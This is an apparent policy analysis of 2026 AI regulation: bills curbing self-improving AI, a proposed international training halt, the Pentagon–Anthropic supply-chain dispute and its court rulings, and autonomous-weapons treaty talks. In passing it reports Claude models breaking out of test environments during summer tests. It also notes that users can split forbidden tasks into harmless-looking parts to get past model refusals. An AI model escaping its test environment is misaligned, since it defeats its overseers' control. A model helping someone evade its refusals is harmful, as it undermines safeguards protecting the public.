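State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 11 would temporarily halt the development of recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). SB 27 is less restrictive and would let AI-driven research continue at a slower pace. The wider package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

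At the federal level, the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow. This limit would apply directly to what people fear, whereas SB 27 limits one of its causes. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, so a test could show that a model had exceeded the limit only after the model existed. CAISI could reduce this problem by requiring periodic tests during training and stopping a run if the model improved too quickly.

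The broadest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

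A ban on superintelligence needs something like the precursor traits. Without them, a company could keep denying that its system was superintelligent until it was too late to act. But a trait that appears early enough to serve as a warning will probably appear in some models that people already use. For example, if lawmakers chose the ability to break out of a test environment, the ban would cover models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already built by the summer of 2026. If they chose an ability that no current model had, they might not get any warning.

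Sanders and Casar could reduce this problem by exempting existing models or by defining each trait by degree. For instance, they could prohibit a system that completes a whole AI research project without help but allow one that writes code for a human researcher. Some supporters might not want to exempt existing models, because they think today's most capable ones are already too dangerous.

Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and described it as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. This ban would be easier to defend because it would prohibit an activity inside a few companies, and most people could keep using their current AI products. But companies already use AI to write much of their code, so a ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop much ordinary work. The law could instead ban only research with no human involvement, but then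 a company could comply by having someone approve the work without reviewing it. SB 27 partly avoids this problem by limiting how much research a company can do and which models it can use.

### A proposal for an international halt

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

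The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be free of controls. Some open-weight models released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, are estimated to have used more than 10²⁴ operations.

The United States and China would not trust each other to comply, so most of the plan concerns verification. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,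 would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

A rough calculation shows how the chip limit fits the thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule in secret but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

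That protection would disappear if training methods kept improving. With a threefold gain every year, the computation needed to match a model at the upper limit would fall after five years to

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations,

which the same 16 chips could perform in about a week. This is why the agreement would also restrict research into better AI methods. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

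The research restriction is the least attractive part of the plan and the hardest to enforce, because a few researchers with a new idea are harder to detect than a data centre that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a state might run a secret programme. They would respond to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions first and, if those failed, let countries disrupt the project by other means. Governments could lift the halt once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked.

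The plan mainly controls training, and events have already weakened it. Scher and colleagues warned that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. Otherwise governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require "more invasive measures". No model has caused a catastrophe, but after Claude Mythos Preview and the summer's break-ins, negotiators would probably have to include some limits on use.

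Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as earlier arms control agreements did, and adding restrictions as support grows.

### Public opinion

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, reports a spring 2025 survey of about 3,000 adults. Given a choice, about 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

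The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

Neither result shows majority support for a bill like SB 27. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular on its own, and didn't mention a specific limit. The institute's figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and few people would object to proof of safety if it had no downsides. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which have probably increased support for a slowdown.

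### Relocation and delayed benefits

A company that dislikes SB 27 could leave California. Much of the computing that the state's AI companies use is already elsewhere, and it is unclear whether California can limit research that a company does in Texas. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California set welfare standards for pork sold in the state, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that law regulated sales, while SB 27 regulates what a company does before it sells anything. Leaving would still hurt a company, because many of the researchers live around San Francisco and some would resign rather than move. A bill meant to gain a year might also achieve much of its purpose before a large company could relocate.

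A federal limit would prevent companies from avoiding it by moving to another state, but it would not restrain foreign competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They want an international agreement partly for that reason.

Slower development also delays whatever good the next models would do. SB 27 limits this cost by letting companies sell a new model while their own researchers wait to use it, though later models would arrive more slowly. A decades-long halt would cost far more, as Scher and colleagues admit. Suppose that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay costs a million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than

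1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could easily believe that a year of safety research would reduce it by that much. But if the year passed without useful research, or a less careful developer took the lead, the delay might not reduce the risk at all.

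## Military discretion and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Most of the rules proposed for AI companies would not change how armed forces use the models they buy. In the United States, the practical limits on military AI come from existing law, Pentagon policy and the terms on which companies sell the Pentagon their models. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two of those terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and neither side contests most of the facts in it.

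### The case for military discretion

Supporters of military discretion argue that elected leaders and their commanders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use AI, within the law. They argue this because voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, while nobody elected the chief executive of an AI company. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides disagree about whether a company makes a military decision when it sells a product with conditions attached.

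An army also has to know that its tools will work. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its terms. An officer facing a missile attack has no time for that call. Even a clearly written ban can leave doubt about, for example, whether it covers a system that chooses which of 40 incoming drones to shoot down first. A commander who isn't sure may leave the system off.

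Rivals may not accept such limits. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones, so both have developed drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. If a force's weapons always need a radio link, jamming could disable them when they are needed most. If the best American developers won't help, the Pentagon has to use a worse model or go without one.

AI might also make attacks more precise. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can hold its fire in situations where a soldier would shoot in self-defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do. That is possible, but the weapon would have to recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, or a farmer carrying a rifle, which general-purpose language models were not designed to do.

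These arguments are strongest if existing law already prohibits the worst uses. American forces must distinguish fighters from civilians whatever weapon they use, and the Constitution limits searches of Americans. But no federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the most specific American rule on them is a Pentagon policy.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, weapons must allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. The US government told other countries in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends armed drones over a stretch of the front for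 two hours to destroy tanks could satisfy the directive, even if the drones select which tanks to hit.

The directive sets stricter requirements for engineering. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must pass another review before troops can use it, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Michael, who argued for fewer restrictions on Claude, holds the research post, so he also helps decide which autonomous weapons the military may develop.

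Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. They include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and weapons whose operator picks the targets, even if software finds and ranks the candidates first. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but lawyers must still review the weapon. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, the secretary can change it without Congress's approval.

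Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 favours speed. One of its headings is "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, a judgment that is harder to defend after the summer's break-ins.

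The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) that a 30 November memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A single command might apply the directive more consistently than scattered programmes, but it would also have a strong interest in getting its weapons through the review.

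### How the dispute began

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. The company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

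In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Better models could remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

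Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential to it.

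Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract on the morning of 4 March, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

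The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, mainly because other customers would leave.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case. Each law lets him exclude a supplier from certain computer systems if he finds in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The two laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in ways that mattered.

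| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A defence law of the 2010 Congress | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
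| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly. She reasoned that if insisting on a contract term made a company an adversary, the law would place no real limit on the secretary.

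By then the government had largely abandoned its technical argument. In a memo of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still argued that the department could no longer trust the company.

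Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk was higher because Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if the company had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and officials had kept praising its work. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

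The procedure was also poor. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the measures took effect, and Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive alternatives, though the law requires it. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, which is difficult to explain if the Pentagon feared sabotage.

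The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin accepted that it may choose any supplier it likes.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed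 Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation overseas. The department was left "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

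Lin had described the same kind of evidence very differently. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The disagreement about the overseas operation came from an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Her account is more detailed and makes the risk look small. Still, a commander would understandably be uneasy about a supplier whose executives ask questions during an operation.

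The harder legal issue is whether the 2018 act covers a company that acts openly and means no harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority read "manipulate" a product to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and "deny" its use to mean decline to allow it. On this reading, no bad motive is necessary, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

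Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the text and its history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicate a different kind of threat.

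The majority has a reasonable argument from the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But courts usually read a catch-all phrase in the light of the words before it, and publishing a product's licence terms isn't normally a form of sabotage. The majority's reading would also cover a lot of ordinary software, such as a program that is licensed for 500 users and doesn't admit any more. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but judges are reluctant to second-guess such a finding.

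The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. In urgent cases, the 2018 act allows the government to act first and give notice afterwards. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. That convincingly explains a decision to stop buying Claude, but it fits less well with Hegseth's announcement, in which he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and tried to cut it off from customers with no connection to the military.

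On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when his article appeared.

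For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with defence contractors whose use of Claude is unrelated to the military. The government's appeal against her earlier, temporary order had been on hold until the Washington court ruled, so a second appeals court may still rule on the dispute.

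### The case for limits set by suppliers

A developer knows things about its model that a customer doesn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from doubts about the department's expertise in running operations. Engineers in other industries routinely set limits based on this kind of knowledge. A company that makes helicopter engines, for example, sets a maximum temperature, and few generals would see that as interference with military command.

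The break-ins by Claude models during the summer's tests strengthened this argument. A model that misjudges whether its target is part of an exercise should not choose targets in a war. Anthropic did not know about those incidents in February, but they are the sort of failure it worried about.

The technical argument is weaker for surveillance, where the danger is that Claude would do the job well. Here Anthropic's case rests on gaps in the law. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant. Until recently, a shortage of analysts limited what agencies could do with the data. A model that can read all of it removes that limit without breaking any law, and "all lawful uses" would permit this until Congress or the courts restricted it.

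Suppliers are also free not to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, and the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years. A customer that agrees to a condition keeps its authority, because it can refuse and buy elsewhere. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, so this is not a dispute between the military and the technology industry.

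Critics can fairly reply that another supplier might set worse limits. A company could refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally, or change its terms when it got a new owner. People who like Anthropic's two limits might not accept a limit they disliked from a company they distrusted. The Pentagon will buy elsewhere if only one supplier refuses, but if all of them refuse together, they have a veto over national defence and voters cannot remove them. Private limits are therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure while lawmakers decide what the law should be.

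### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI published parts of that contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment and allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, so this clause may forbid little that was otherwise allowed. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the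 directive later would not loosen the contract. That reading would offer some protection against later changes if a court accepted it.

The company strengthened the terms on surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism. The amended contract rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. As written, this comes close to one of the two assurances that Anthropic wanted, although the word "intentional" could still allow incidental collection. The amendment also suggests that the two sides disagreed about less than Hegseth implied.

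Google reached a classified agreement in the spring that allows its model to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. The agreement reportedly states that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. That statement records the parties' intent and would be hard to enforce.

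In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost its biggest government customer, so his judgment warrants some caution. But he was right about the main difference, which is that Anthropic's two limits applied even to lawful uses, while OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on what the law and the Pentagon already require.

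### What a contract can and cannot control

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to refuse some requests, running software that detects and sometimes blocks misuse, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker monitoring. The software records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Once the Pentagon has the model, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off. Lin concluded that this made the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

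If an intelligence officer had used Claude Gov to compile profiles of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from the press, if at all. It could then have sued or ended the contract, but the profiles would already have existed, and the government might have told the court that the evidence was secret.

The contract would still have had some effect. Government lawyers read contracts, most officials try to comply with them, and an employee who objects to an order can point to the clause it breaks. The supplier can also refuse to deliver its next model, which is a serious threat when a model falls behind its competitors within months.

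Training can work where a contract can't, because the model may refuse a request that nobody outside the department sees. But a refusal depends on the information in the request. A model that identifies vehicles in a photograph can't determine whether its answer will go to an analyst or a missile, and a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. The Pentagon can also test each new version before using it and reject one that refuses too much.

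A supplier has more control over a model if it runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI says that its agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud deployment, with safety systems that the company operates and security-cleared staff who stay involved. If so, OpenAI is better able than Anthropic was to notice misuse and to interrupt an operation. The Pentagon signed this agreement after objecting to a veto that Anthropic had no technical means of using, and OpenAI might have those means.

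A limit in one company's contract does not bind its competitors, however. The Pentagon had a replacement for Claude the same day, and any supplier that insists on a limit risks losing the work to one that doesn't. Only a law or a treaty could set limits that apply to every model the armed forces buy.

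## Legal limits on autonomous weapons and other military AI

An act of Congress or an international treaty could limit military AI regardless of who is in government or which company supplies the model. People who want such limits mostly accept that armed forces will use AI. They want to forbid a few uses, above all machines that choose which people to kill, and to set conditions on others. They also want to act early. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, so a ban would probably not take away a weapon that armies already depend on.

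### What the laws of war require

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected.

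These rules require someone to judge a specific situation at a specific time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and monitors how armies apply them, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) why autonomous weapons make this difficult. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The person who launches it doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The law puts its duties on people, so that person has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

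For some targets, the user of an autonomous weapon can predict whether an attack will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. A warship or a military radar is a "military objective by nature" and will almost certainly still be one in an hour. A bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a bus that carried troops but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A person's status is even harder to predict, because it can change in seconds and the only sign may be a dropped rifle. It is unlawful to attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and a civilian loses protection only while taking part in the fighting.

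Proportionality is also difficult for software to assess because the value of destroying a target depends on the commander's plan. Software might count the people near a bridge, but the value of destroying the bridge may be high before an enemy column crosses and close to zero afterwards.

The ICRC argues that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons, because using a weapon whose behavior nobody can understand or predict is "tantamount to blind firing". That would probably rule out weapons that keep learning after launch and some swarms whose members react to one another. Unlike the ICRC, governments that oppose a treaty conclude that no new law is needed if existing law already forbids the worst weapons. But states disagree about how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and a specific prohibition would leave them less room to interpret the law in their own favor.

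### Responsibility, dignity and escalation

If an autonomous drone kills a family fleeing in a van, a prosecutor might find nobody to charge, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The commander didn't choose the van, the programmer didn't know the family existed, and the manufacturer sold a weapon that had passed its tests. In a joint appeal published by the ICRC in August, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned of a world "where accountability is increasingly elusive".

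A state still has to answer for what its forces do with autonomous weapons, which narrows the gap in accountability. A law could also hold whoever activates the weapon responsible for every strike. But a commander would think it unfair to go to prison for a software error, and a court might agree. Such a rule is reasonable only if the weapon is so predictable that activating it amounts to choosing what it will hit.

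The argument from human dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, a decision to kill someone is so grave that another person has to make it. A sceptic can reply that an artillery crew shelling a square on a map doesn't think about anyone in particular either. This disagreement can't be resolved with casualty figures, but governments have accepted reasoning like the dignity argument before. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, although it is lawful to kill the same soldiers.

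Escalation is a more practical worry. Suppose two hostile states each guard a border with 200 armed machines, and each machine wrongly opens fire once in 100,000 hours. Together they would produce

400 × 8,760 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 35

false attacks a year. Soldiers also shoot by mistake, but the other side usually has time to ask what happened. Machines could answer each other's fire before anyone picked up a phone. Financial markets had a taste of this on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging and most of the way back within about half an hour. The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades afterwards, which nobody can do with a missile strike. The danger is greatest for machines that may attack across a border. A gun that can only shoot down incoming missiles is much less likely to start a war.

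### The two-tier proposal

The ICRC and many governments want a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. According to an advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026), the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

The treaty would prohibit unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit weapons designed or used to target people, which the ICRC's working paper defines as those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording follows the 1997 landmine treaty, and the ICRC regards a mine as a crude autonomous weapon.

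For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would set limits:

- They could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.
- Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Each use would have limits on its duration, area and scale.
- A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time. The weapon would need a way to be switched off or, where necessary, to destroy or disable itself.

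Campaigners often call their goal "meaningful human control", a requirement that a person understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force. The phrase is weak as a legal standard because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what is meaningful. The ICRC's limits are easier to apply because a military lawyer can check an area and a time limit before launch. The United States prefers the term "human judgment", which the Pentagon's directive uses.

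### A drone that hunts vehicles for an hour

Suppose an army wants to send out a drone that will destroy vehicles within 3 kilometres of a crossroads for one hour, without further instructions.

A target profile of "vehicles" is too broad, since most trucks and cars are not military by nature, so the army would have to narrow it to something like tanks. A tank's crew would probably die in the attack, but the ban on targeting people would not apply because the sensors detect the tank. This is odd if the objection to autonomous weapons is about dignity. The ban makes more sense as a rule about distinction, meaning telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, because a tank's status as a military target rarely changes, though its crew may abandon it or try to surrender.

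An hour is also a long time. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could start 60 kilometres outside the zone and still arrive before the hunt ended. The commander would therefore have to think about traffic from an area of up to

π × 63² ≈ 12,500 square kilometres.

If the drone hunted for only ten minutes, the vehicle could come from no more than 10 kilometres outside the zone, and the area would shrink to

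π × 13² ≈ 530 square kilometres.

Where the army uses the drone may matter even more than how accurate it is. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. On open ground with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, it would pick out an average of 9.5 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles. In a town with 2 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 1.9 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, so the civilian share of its targets would be

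5 ÷ (5 + 1.9) ≈ 72 per cent.

The software is equally good in both places.

| Version of the drone | Under the ICRC's proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Hunts tanks on empty ground for ten minutes, with an operator watching | Probably allowed |
| Hunts any truck | Forbidden, because trucks are not military by nature |
| Hunts tanks in an inhabited town | Forbidden in that place |
| Hunts the soldiers around the tanks | Prohibited outright |
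| Changes its own target profile in flight | Prohibited as unpredictable |
| Hunts tanks, but the enemy jams its radio link | Probably has to stop |
| Finishes an attack on a tank that its pilot had already picked | Not an autonomous weapon |

The last two rows are relevant to the military's argument about jamming. The ICRC's definition doesn't cover a drone that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, so Russia and Ukraine could keep many of the drones they have developed to resist jamming. An army would only have to give up letting a drone look for new targets after it loses contact with its operator.

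### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

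The experts agreed on their elements on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, records the delegations' reactions. Most welcomed an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and a requirement for control and human judgment. Italy said this control may be direct or indirect. "Indirect" might be read to include a programmer's decisions months before a battle, which would make the requirement rather weak.

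Several delegations regretted what the group had removed to get consensus. Austria complained of "many partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Brazil said the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and did not recognise the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC noted in its working paper that the July draft already lacked a ban on targeting people and had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Much of the two-tier proposal was therefore missing before the November conference began.

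Russia told the meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The United States praised the agreed text but wanted more time. It wanted a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how countries apply existing law. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), the United States later proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

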